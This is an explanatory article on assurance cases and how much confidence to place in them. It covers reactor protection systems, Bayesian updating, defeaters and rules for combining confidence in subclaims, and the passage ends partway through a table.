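# How confident to be in an assurance case

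## What is an assurance case, and what is confidence in one?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property. Most are safety cases, but some argue for other properties, such as security or reliability. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists aerospace, railways, cars and healthcare among the fields that use assurance cases. Someone has to decide whether an aircraft may fly or a reactor may start up, and the case sets out the reasons for allowing it.

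Those reasons fall short of proof, so an evaluator who has read the whole case and found nothing wrong must still decide how strongly to believe its conclusion. The evaluator's confidence is that strength of belief, expressed as a probability. Doubt is the remainder, so 95% confidence leaves 5% doubt.

### From rules to arguments

For most of industrial history, safety meant following rules based on earlier accidents. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives the example of Hartley Colliery, where 204 miners suffocated in 1862 after the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft. British law then required at least two outlets for every seam. Such rules don't protect against hazards nobody has encountered yet, and new designs bring new hazards.

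In 1972 a British committee under Lord Robens proposed that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that the offshore industry adopt safety cases based on this approach. Within a decade reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%, though we can't tell from a before-and-after comparison how much of the drop the safety cases caused.

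The nuclear industry had been writing safety cases for its designs as narratives since the 1950s. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that used computers for more functions, including emergency shutdown. According to Rushby, the engineers had no good way to fit a computer into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. That argument took on its current layered form during the 1990s. Researchers have recently tried the same form on AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), for example, works through a case about the misuse of AI models for cyberattacks.

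The company responsible for a plant owns the safety case and answers for it in law, even where others have drafted parts of it, according to *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026. Independent assessors and the regulator evaluate the case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, stress that assessors review the case rather than rebuild it, though they may commission their own analyses. The effort this takes varies widely. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, report that for the Sizewell B nuclear power station the purchaser put about as much effort into checking the computer-based protection system as the developer had put into making it. In defence, checking may take a few per cent of the development budget. Regulators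 read samples of the case, which ONR chooses to expose weaknesses. The verdict can be mixed. Of 15 assessments that ONR (2025) made of a periodic safety review at Sizewell B, 12 found the review adequate, but ONR also concluded that the operator had not gone through its own safety case as fully as good practice required.

### A small case for a reactor protection system

Sizewell B has two protection systems, a computer-based primary one and a hard-wired backup. In a 1991 answer in UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, a minister said that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. A much simplified case for such a system is enough to show the parts of an assurance case.

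The system monitors temperatures, pressures and other readings, and shuts the reactor down when they pass a limit. It rarely has to act. Each time it must act is called a demand, and engineers measure its reliability by the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails at the next demand. (For a system that works continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a failure rate per hour is more natural.) Shutting the plant down for no reason is also a failure, but the pfd doesn't include such failures, and engineers set a separate limit for them.

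| Part of the case | In the example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The pfd of the protection system is below 1 in 10,000. |
| Subclaims, one for each heading on a list of hazards | The pfd is below 1 in 10,000 for demands that begin with a loss of coolant; likewise for a stopped coolant pump, an unplanned rise in power, and so on. |
| Sideclaim | Every situation that calls for a shutdown falls under exactly one heading on the list. |
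| Lower subclaims, for loss of coolant | The written requirements call for a shutdown in every coolant loss that needs one. The system departs from those requirements on fewer than 1 in 10,000 such demands. |
| Evidence | The record of the hazard analysis, the report of a review of the requirements, and the log of tests on simulated demands. |

The figure in the top claim is ambitious but not absurd. Sizewell B needed a pfd of 1 in 1,000 from its computer system and 1 in 10,000 from the hard-wired backup. In 1991 the inspectorate considered 1 in 10,000 about the best that anyone could practicably demonstrate for software.

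Steps join these statements. The top step divides the claim by hazard. This works because the overall pfd is an average of the pfds under the separate headings, weighted by how often each kind of demand occurs. If those pfds are all below 1 in 10,000, their average must be too. The step needs its sideclaim because this holds only if the list of hazards is complete and has no overlaps. For example, a coolant loss that coincides with a rise in power needs its own heading.

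Below that, the subclaim about coolant loss follows from the two beneath it. If the requirements are right for every such situation, the system can fail only by departing from them, so a limit on how often it departs from them also limits how often it fails. Finally, some steps bring in evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby would take each in two stages, first to a claim about something measured ("the system shut down the simulated reactor in every test") and then to a claim about something useful ("it will depart from its requirements on fewer than 1 in 10,000 real demands").

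### Validity and soundness

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose the engineers forgot a hazard, such as a blocked cooling-water intake. The argument for the protection system is still valid, because its conclusion still follows from the list of hazards, but it is not sound, because the list is incomplete. Software cannot check soundness, but it can check validity in the restricted kind of argument that Bloomfield and Rushby favour, by confirming that everything connects and that every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption.

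A step can be deductive or inductive. In a deductive step, if the statements below are true, the one above must be true. Both of the upper steps in the example are deductive. In an inductive step, the statements below strongly support the one above but don't guarantee it. The step from the test log to a statement about real demands is inductive, because a system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000, ten times too high, still has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a failure.

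The engineers who devised structured safety cases accepted inductive steps throughout, since nobody can test every path through a program or know everything about its surroundings. Rushby would confine them to the places where evidence enters. His reason is that no agreed standard exists for judging an inductive step, and authors who are unsure whether theirs is good enough tend to pile on extra items just in case. Bloomfield and Rushby put it more sharply. If the subclaims merely suggest the claim above them, then either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a danger. Rushby himself called the proposal radical and left open whether it would prove workable. It certainly does not make doubt go away. Take the sideclaim out of the hazard step and the step becomes inductive; put it back and the step is deductive again, with all the doubt now in the sideclaim. Still,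 that is a gain, because a reviewer can attack a written sentence more easily than an unspoken assumption. (A specific reason for doubting some part of a case is a defeater, and one that the evaluators knowingly accept is a residual doubt.)

### Where judgement enters

The list of hazards is the clearest example. The evidence that it is complete is usually that competent people carefully applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis, but they could still have missed something. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, wanted computers to check the logic of safety cases, yet even his scheme needed a rule for accepting the hazard list "because an expert says so". He suspected that showing such knowledge to be complete would be much harder than showing it to be correct. Past software failures support his suspicion. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed because software from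 Ariane 4 met launch conditions it was not designed for, and Littlewood and colleagues observe that many apparent software failures arose in this way, in situations that the designers had thought impossible or never considered.

The test log records simulated demands, because real demands on a reactor protection system are too rare to supply the evidence. The mix of simulated demands must match the mix the system will face in operation. If the tests include more easy shutdowns and fewer awkward ones than real operation will, a log with no failures is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone must also judge the result of every test correctly.

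The value of the requirements review depends on its reviewers. An evaluator can look up their training and examination results, but it is harder to tell whether they resisted pressure to approve. ONR lists expert judgement without enough rigour and challenge as a symptom of a poor safety case. Its guide also reproduces findings from the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people. One of the faults listed is writing a safety case to argue that the system is safe instead of looking for reasons it might be unsafe.

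### Chance, ignorance and belief

Software failures can be described with probabilities, even though a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. Littlewood and colleagues identify two main sources of uncertainty. Nobody knows which demand will come next, or what state the reactor will be in when it does. Engineers also don't know which of the untried inputs would cause a failure, since they would have fixed the fault if they did.

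Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as which demand comes next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of our knowledge, such as whether the program has a fault and where. More study can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. An engineer who knew every fault and how often each kind of demand occurs could calculate the probability of failure on demand (pfd) exactly, but still couldn't predict whether the next demand would end in failure. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), an assurance case has to describe both kinds of uncertainty and carry them through its argument. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues consider much of the uncertainty about safety claims to be epistemic, and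 conclude that expert judgement will still have a role.

A probability for an epistemic matter, such as whether the hazard list is complete, expresses how strongly a particular person believes the claim, given what that person knows. It is called a subjective probability. It cannot be a frequency, because the list is either complete or incomplete and there is no long run of identical lists to count. An assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no critical faults believes there is a 5% chance that it has some. A colleague may assign a different probability without making an arithmetic mistake, but both assessors' numbers must obey the laws of probability, which determine how a belief should change when new evidence comes in.

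Bayes' rule is the law in question. Write C for the claim and E for the evidence, and read the upright bar as "given":

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [ P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C) ]

P(C) is the prior, the assessor's confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(C | E) is the posterior, their confidence afterwards. The change from prior to posterior depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

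Suppose the claim is that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 10,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the assessor considers only two values, 1 in 20,000, which makes the claim true, and 1 in 1,000, which makes it false. From the design and the reviews, she is 80% confident in the claim. The system then passes 1,000 independent simulated demands without a failure. The chance of this result is 95% if the claim is true and 37% if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence in the claim rises to (0.95 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.37 × 0.20) = 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.074), or about 91%.

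Her final confidence depends on her prior. A colleague with a prior of 50% ends at 72% after the same tests. It also depends on what she thinks the system would be like if the claim were false. If the bad value were 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the tests would barely help her distinguish the two possibilities, and her confidence would rise only from 80% to 82%.

### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

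That example contains two different probabilities, which are easy to confuse. "The pfd is below 1 in 10,000" is a claim about the protection system that contains a probability, and it is true or false regardless of what anyone believes. The 91% is the assessor's confidence that the claim is true. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) includes this distinction in its definition, under which a case supports a claim at a particular level of confidence. An assessor can also be more or less confident in a claim that contains no probability, such as the sideclaim about the hazard list.

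Quoting one number without the other can mislead. The assessor is 91% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000, but when she averages over her two possible values, the chance of failure at the next demand is about 1 in 7,500, which is higher than 1 in 10,000. Two thirds of that risk comes from the 9% of doubt, because the system would be much worse if the claim were false.

This distinction was central to a dispute over the licensing of Sizewell B. The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software met its target of 1 in 1,000, based on the quality of the development process, analysis of the product and a programme of tests. Others also wanted tests on simulated demands that were statistically representative of real ones. According to Littlewood and colleagues, nobody expected these tests to justify a better figure. They were meant to increase confidence in the same figure,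 and there seemed to be no objective way to decide whether the extra confidence was necessary.

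## Why is it not enough to judge the argument sound?

The dispute over extra tests at Sizewell B makes sense only if people can accept the same claim to different degrees.

Two arguments can both be judged sound and still deserve different degrees of confidence, because a sound argument needs true premises, and an evaluator can only collect reasons for believing that they are true. Bloomfield and Rushby admit this, although soundness is the most important test in Assurance 2.0, their method for building and judging assurance cases. For example, two cases for a reactor protection system might make the same claims by the same steps. For one of them, a single engineer spent a week listing hazards from a checklist. For the other, two teams worked separately for three months, used different methods and arrived at the same list. An evaluator might find nothing wrong with either case and judge both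 sound, but it would be odd for her to be equally confident in them. She might be 90% confident that the first list is complete and 99% confident that the second is.

### Logic doubt and epistemic doubt

Rushby divides doubts about a safety case into two kinds. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from what we think we know. Epistemic doubt is about that knowledge itself, which covers the system's hazards, requirements and environment, and how its makers built it. He sees the same division in the old engineering distinction between verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?").

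Computers can remove most of the doubt about an argument's logic. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) entered a small example safety case with three hazards into PVS, a program that checks proofs. Within seconds, PVS confirmed that the conclusion followed from the premises. It also listed the premises that somebody had to sign off: that the safety claim was the appropriate one, that these three hazards were the only ones, that one of them could not occur, that the other two were rare enough, and that the software met the required standard. PVS could not show that these premises were true.

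Checking the logic is still worthwhile. Rushby reports that theorem provers have repeatedly found flaws in arguments he had been sure were correct, though he did not know how often bad logic threatens real safety cases. But an argument with good logic can still be very doubtful if its premises are. Rushby had also used PVS to check a version of the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists. The proof is formally correct, and most readers will respond by scrutinizing its premises.

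In 2013, Rushby traced all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft either to faulty requirements for the wider system or to software requirements that did not match them. Even a perfect proof that the software met its requirements would not have prevented any of these incidents.

One way to reduce epistemic doubt is to claim less. A simulation of a car's brakes contains equations for the exact deceleration in all sorts of conditions, and any of them could be wrong. The safety case may only need a maximum stopping distance, which engineers can check more easily. Some doubt about the premises will remain, and Rushby's suggestion in 2010 was to represent it by attaching a probability to them. (Combining several such probabilities is hard, largely because they may not be independent.)

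### Does a stricter standard remove the problem?

Bloomfield and Rushby require more than premises that seem plausible. The argument must be indefeasible, a term they take from the theory of knowledge. An argument is indefeasible when people have examined the possible objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts may remain, provided that the evaluators know about them and have concluded that they don't affect the decision. Developers and assessors can also use this standard to judge when they can stop.

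With a standard this demanding, a degree of confidence may seem unnecessary if nothing credible would change the decision. This view has some merit, because an evaluator who reports 95% confidence may be covering up a gap in the argument that somebody could have repaired. Requiring indefeasibility makes people repair the gap or openly accept it.

However, the definition of "indefeasible" requires people to be *confident* that no important doubts remain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, say that a case stops being indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. No one can confirm that there are none by inspecting the case. Calling a case indefeasible therefore means that confidence in it has passed a high threshold, and two arguments can pass that threshold by different margins. The threshold also depends on the decision. A small chance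 that a supplier misreported a sensor's failure rate might not matter for equipment that saves the plant money, but it could matter a great deal for the system that shuts down the reactor.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that soundness "lacks graduation", and they offer a thought experiment. If a sound case used somewhat weaker evidence, such as a less thorough kind of testing, it would still be sound, but we would surely be less confident in its top claim.

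Their example compares two measures of how much of a program the tests have exercised. Suppose the system must shut the reactor down if the temperature *or* the pressure is out of limits, but a programmer typed "and" instead of "or". Branch coverage requires tests that send the program both ways at this point. Two tests are enough, one with both readings out of limits and one with neither, and the faulty program passes both. The stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each reading can change the outcome by itself. These include a test with high temperature and normal pressure, which the faulty program fails.

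Anyone who knows about MC/DC has a credible reason to doubt the weaker case. For a reactor, that doubt may be enough to make the case unsound, as a defender of the yes-or-no verdict could argue. For a less critical system, the same doubt might not change the decision, so the weaker case would pass. The evaluator would then have two sound cases and good reason to trust one more than the other.

When a decision depends on a number, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating that number in the claim, because the argument must then justify it. This does not settle how confident to be in the claim.

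### Graduated assurance

Regulators rely on differences in confidence whenever they ask for less rigour where failure would do less harm, a practice called graduated assurance. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, sets objectives for developers at four levels, from level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic down to level D for software whose failure would have minor effects. Level A has 71 objectives, level B has 69, level C has 62 and level D has 26. MC/DC is one of the two objectives dropped between A and B. At level D, developers no longer need the detailed low-level requirements that stand between the high-level requirements and the code, so a reviewer must judge in one large step whether the code meets the high-level requirements.

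Each step down in level loses some confidence, or the extra objectives would be a waste of money. The number of objectives dropped doesn't measure how much is lost. Two disappear between levels A and B and 36 between C and D, but nobody supposes that the step from C to D loses eighteen times as much confidence. On Bloomfield and Rushby's reading of the aviation rules, level A is suitable for a failure probability of 1 in a billion and level D for 1 in 1,000. Level A has 45 more objectives than level D, but that number doesn't explain why the probabilities differ by a factor of a million.

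Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want a graded measure in addition to soundness. It would help developers check that a more expensive case provides more confidence, and show them which parts most need further work. They put little weight on the absolute values. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adopts their method for the same kind of comparison, which should be useful even if the method cannot give a trustworthy probability for the top claim.

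### How confidence affects risk

Comparisons don't tell a regulator whether to let a reactor start. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate the confidence that a decision requires from the confidence that the argument provides. The amount required depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. Bloomfield (2024), in *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, connects the two with a model that he calls a chain of confidence. In general form it is

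R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_notok

P_ok is the confidence that the claim is true. R_ok is the risk if it is true, R_notok is the risk if it is false, and R is the overall risk. The formula averages R_ok and R_notok, weighted by how likely the assessor thinks the claim is to be true or false. For the protection system, R_ok is the pfd in the claim, R_notok is the highest pfd the system could have if the claim is false, and R is the expected pfd.

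Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no worse than 1 in 10,000. If the claim is wrong, the system could fail on every demand. In that case the expected pfd is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 100, which is a hundred times worse than the claim. Suppose instead that she has good reason to think the pfd is at most 1 in 100 even if the claim is wrong. The expected pfd is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2 in 10,000.

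| Confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000 | Expected failures in 10,000 demands, if a wrong claim could mean certain failure | Expected failures in 10,000 demands, if a wrong claim means a pfd of at most 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,001 | 10.9 |
| 99% | 101 | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 11 | 1.1 |

In the middle column, almost all the risk comes from her doubt. If the developers improved the claim to 1 in 100,000 and her confidence stayed at 99%, the expected number of failures would fall only from 101 to about 100. More confidence in the original claim would reduce that number far more.

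Bloomfield and colleagues arrived at the middle column in 2007 by asking what follows if an expert will state only one belief. Suppose the expert has doubt x that the pfd is below y. Many patterns of belief fit that statement. The worst puts probability 1 − x on a pfd of y and probability x on a pfd of 1. The chance of failure at the next demand is then (1 − x) × y + x, which equals x + y − xy. This is the chain-of-confidence formula if failure is certain when the expert's belief is wrong.

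Meeting a target this way requires both the doubt and the claimed pfd to be smaller than the target. Bloomfield and colleagues had seen safety cases in which engineers who needed a pfd of 1 in 1,000 argued for 1 in 10,000, so that they could treat the weaker figure as practically certain. Under the worst-case formula, this works only if they are at least 99.91% confident in the stronger figure. For a target of 1 in 100,000, they would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

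It is harsh to assume that a system with a wrong claim fails every time. An expert who could show that the claim was not wrong by more than a factor of 100 would get the figures in the right-hand column, but Bloomfield and colleagues consider such a limit harder to defend. Strigini (2025) suggests that safety analyses often contain the material for one, which he calls a backup claim. For example, even if the main claim of 1 in 10 million is wrong, other facts may support 1 in 10,000. With 99% confidence in the main claim and a backup that is certain, the expected probability of failure is about 1 in a million. Without the backup, it could be 1 in 100. The backup would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see such material. Strigini thinks they are right, though someone who only judged whether the argument was sound would have no reason to want it.

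Doubt raises the expected pfd under milder assumptions too. Because a pfd cannot go below zero, beliefs about a small one tend to be lopsided, with a long tail of bad values. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled an expert who thinks the most likely pfd is 3 in 1,000 and is 67% confident that it is below 1 in 100. With the lopsided curve they used, the average came out at 1 in 100, more than three times the most likely value. They also asked 12 experts to judge a real safety function. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that the pfd was below 1 in 100, but the average pfd implied by their answers was about 1 in 100. (How far to trust such judgements is a separate problem.)

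Much British safety regulation requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. A study of computers in the nuclear industry proposed a companion rule, that people should be as confident as reasonably practicable in their claims. The idea was sensible, since extra analysis can reduce the expected risk without changing the system, but as of 2007 nobody had adopted it.

### Judging confidence without numbers

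Few people in the industry calculate confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory, two other ways of calculating it, were also each named by at most two. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), people usually rely instead on expert judgement combined with a search for defeaters.

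**Searching for defeaters.** Suppose a reviewer suspects that the simulated demands on the protection system were too easy. She may at first note only that something looks wrong, then investigate until she can state a specific defeater, such as "the tests included fewer slow coolant leaks than the plant will have". Somebody then gathers evidence for or against it, perhaps from plant records. If the defeater is correct, the developers must run better tests, change the system or openly accept the doubt. If it is mistaken, they can keep the investigation on file for later reviewers with the same worry.

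In Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme, the challenged claim counts as unsupported until somebody answers the defeater. Even a confirmed defeater usually leaves the claim unsupported rather than false. The protection system may handle slow leaks well, but the tests haven't shown it.

*Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments* (Jarzębowicz and Wardziński, 2015) describes how Goodenough and colleagues classify defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim directly, as a failed shutdown at a sister plant would. An undermining defeater attacks a premise, for instance by showing that the test log is missing a day of results. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from premises to claim, as the complaint about slow leaks does.

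Jarzębowicz and Wardziński tried a finer list of five types of defeater on a published safety case for an infusion pump, a device that feeds drugs into a patient's bloodstream. The safety part of the case had more than 600 elements, 96 of them claims. The reviewer soon found that an unguided search worked better than going through the list, and recorded 127 defeaters, counting only doubts that seemed credible. A large number was to be expected because the case was an unfinished research draft. But Jarzębowicz and Wardziński could not say whether 127 was high, low or normal, which is a weakness of the method. A long list of defeaters might mean that the reviewer was careful or that the case was bad, and it doesn't show how many defeaters the reviewer missed.

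**Classifying residual doubts.** Developers can't remove every defeater. For example, a system that can survive one failed sensor may still have two failures at once, and people who trace requirements by hand make mistakes. For each doubt the developers accept, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely it is that accepting it was a mistake and how bad the consequences could be. They compare the resulting risk with a threshold for concern and sort the doubts into four classes.

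| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold. Developers must remove it or reduce its risk. | The hazard list may omit a common kind of coolant loss. |
| Minor | One such doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. | A program for checking code cannot settle some questions, so people review them by hand. |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in total. | There are ten such questions, not a hundred. |
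| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold. | The program complains about coding style. |

Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain in the finished case. The classes help reviewers decide where to spend their time, but they don't establish where the threshold should lie. They also depend on rough arithmetic, since ten questions can be acceptable and a hundred unacceptable only if each one adds some risk. The classification doesn't specify how much risk each question adds or how to combine doubts of different kinds, such as ten unsettled questions about the code and a small worry about the sensors.

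**Separate confidence arguments.** *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins et al., 2011) proposes splitting the case in two. The safety argument explains how the system controls each hazard, and everything in it must bear directly on a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument. For the protection system, the safety argument would contain the test results, and the confidence argument would explain why the test equipment was accurate and the simulated demands realistic. Mixing the two makes it harder for reviewers to see which parts of the safety argument have weak support.

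According to Jarzębowicz and Wardziński, the American Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers submit a separate confidence argument. They worry that complete separation makes it hard to see each step alongside the reasons for trusting it, so they attach a small confidence argument to each step. Either way, the confidence argument concludes that confidence is *sufficient*, and somebody still has to decide how much is sufficient. The confidence argument also has premises of its own. If it relies on a calibration certificate for the test equipment, a reviewer can ask why anyone should trust the certificate, and then ask the same about whatever supports it, with no natural place to stop.

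In **eliminative argumentation**, developers build an assurance case by starting from the claim that the system is unsafe and trying to refute every reason for believing so. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein based the method on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a successful use on the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from damage.

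The developers then express confidence as a count of resolved defeaters. If they have identified ten defeaters and resolved eight, they write 8|10 ("eight out of ten"). *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) warns against reading this as an 80% probability, and notes that other authors have criticised using such counts to quantify confidence.

The count doesn't show how serious the two unresolved defeaters are. They could be trivial, or either could be enough to invalidate the case. A team that thinks of only one objection and answers it scores 1|1, while a more careful team that answers 49 out of 50 appears to have left work unfinished. If a reviewer discovers a new defeater in a case that stood at 10|10, the score drops to 10|11, although the case is no worse than before and people now understand it better. Bloomfield advises valuing the coverage, significance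 and diversity of defeaters above their number. That is good advice for a reviewer, but it doesn't turn 10|10 into a value for P_ok, so a regulator still couldn't use the count to work out the expected pfd.

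## How does confidence in the evidence become confidence in the top claim?

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to calculate a figure for confidence in the top claim rather than have a regulator estimate one from reading the whole case. In the method they published in December 2025, assessors first judge whether the argument is sound. If it is, they assign a probability to each item of evidence and each assumption, then work upwards, calculating confidence in each claim from confidence in the claims just beneath it.

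The calculation is mostly addition and multiplication, but it is hard to know when to use each. If an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in three subclaims, her confidence in the claim above them can range from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the rule she picks.

### From the measured claim to the useful claim

Evidence enters the argument in two stages, as the reactor's test log did. In Bloomfield and Rushby's main example, developers run tests based on the requirements and record the coverage. The measured claim is that the tests achieved the target coverage, such as MC/DC. The useful claim is that the software contains no unreachable code, such as old debugging routines. Such code is a hazard because a fault may cause the program to run it, with unpredictable results.

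The measured claim only describes the evidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby normally give it a probability of 1. Nearly all the doubt is in the second stage, which goes from the measured claim E to the useful claim C. The argument uses the posterior P(C | E) as its confidence in C.

The second stage, the step from the measured claim to the useful one, can go wrong even when the measurement is accurate, as a wartime example shows. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and had counted the bullet holes in those that returned from combat. Bloomfield and Rushby report 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because the measured claim is only about planes that came back, the higher figure for the fuselage doesn't show that it needed the armour. A plane can take many hits there and survive, while the planes with badly damaged engines were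 missing from the count. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armour where there were no holes.

### How much did the evidence contribute?

High confidence after seeing the evidence doesn't show that the evidence was any good, since the assessor may have been confident before she saw it. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby model software testing with a small Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain quantities that depend on one another. Before any tests, the assessor is 98.5% confident that the software is correct. By their figures, correct software passes the tests 98.53% of the time and incorrect software 33.07%. After a pass, her confidence rises to 99.49%.

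That sounds excellent, but these tests let through a third of all incorrect programs. An assessor who started at 50% would reach only 75% after the same pass. (The input probabilities printed in the report actually give pass rates of 97.3% and 14.1%. The tests are better on those figures, but most of the final confidence still comes from the prior.)

To measure what the evidence itself contributed, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures. The one they cite most is due to the statistician I. J. Good, and dates from his codebreaking work with Alan Turing during the Second World War:

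Good(C, E) = log[ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

If we write confidence as odds, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1, then by Bayes' rule the evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio inside the brackets. The logarithm of that ratio is positive for supportive evidence, zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for contrary evidence.

For the software tests, the ratio is 0.9853 / 0.3307, or about 3, and its base-10 logarithm, the score, is 0.47. The 1,000 simulated demands on the reactor protection system had a similar score, 0.41, when the bad pfd was 1 in 1,000. Their ratio of 2.6 raised the odds from 4 to 1 to about 10 to 1, or from 80% to 91%. When the bad pfd was 1 in 5,000, the score fell to 0.07.

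An older measure, due to the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares the posterior with the prior:

Keynes(C, E) = log[ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors who dislike naming probabilities can use words instead, with "neutral" standing for 0.5, "confident" for 0.9 and "very confident" for 0.99. If evidence moves an assessor from neutral to confident, Keynes' measure is 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call rather lukewarm. Even a move from neutral to complete certainty would give only 0.30, because a probability of 0.5 can at most double. Good's measure has no upper limit. It gives 0.95 for a move from neutral to confident and 2.0 for neutral to very confident, so it is much better at separating good evidence from very good evidence.

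Both measures give a higher score to evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. They also explain why more of the same evidence adds less each time. Before the first 1,000 simulated demands, the assessor in the reactor example would have put the chance of a run without failures at 83%. After seeing one such run, she puts the chance of a second at 90%. The second run is less surprising and raises her confidence only from 91% to 96%. A different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code, may surprise her more.

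In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, assessors use confirmation measures only to decide whether evidence is good enough to accept. Once they accept it, they pass the posterior probability, which still depends on the prior, up to the higher claims in the argument. This causes problems when they combine several lines of evidence for the same claim.

### Six rules for the same three numbers

Suppose three subclaims support a parent claim, and the assessor's confidence in them is 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Her doubts are therefore 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

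When a step needs all three subclaims, the parent claim can be false only if at least one subclaim is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the separate doubts, so her doubt in the parent is at most 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.45, and her confidence is at least 0.55. This rule is called the **sum of doubts**, or the Fréchet lower bound, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the lower bound on her confidence is zero. The rule holds however the subclaims depend on one another. The worst case occurs when no two subclaims are ever false together, because each doubt then counts in full.

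If the subclaims are independent, so that learning whether one is true doesn't change her confidence in the others, the chance that all three are true is the **product of confidences**, 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.612. Real subclaims are often not independent. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers want to show that programs sharing a computer cannot interfere with each other, and they might argue separately about processor time and memory. But the same operating system may enforce both separations, so one flaw in it could defeat both.

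Sometimes each subclaim builds on the one before. The assessor then needs her confidence in the second given that the first is true, and in the third given that the first two are true. If these are 0.89 and 0.95, and her confidence in the first is 0.9, the **conditional chain** gives 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761. An example is the claim in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers will withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. They must detect an attack, then revise the safety case, then take the system offline. Confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these stages multiply to 22%.

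Other steps need only one of their subclaims to be true. For example, two separate analyses may each be enough to show that a program has no unreachable code. The parent claim is then true whenever the best-supported subclaim is true, so confidence in the parent is at least the **maximum** of the confidences in the subclaims, 0.9. This bound also holds however the subclaims depend on each other. In the worst case, the weaker subclaims are true only when the best-supported one is, so they add no confidence.

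If any one of the three subclaims is enough to support the top claim and their doubts are independent, the assessor loses all support only if all three are wrong. The probability of that is the **product of doubts**, 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.003, so her confidence in the top claim is 0.997.

The last rule is for separate situations. Suppose exactly one of three situations will arise, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and she has confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 that the system will cope with each. Her confidence that it will cope with whatever arises is the **weighted average**, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.865. With equal weights it is 0.85. (In Bloomfield and Rushby's own table the last two weights are the other way round, which would give 0.86, but the total they print is 0.865.)

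| Rule | When it applies | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
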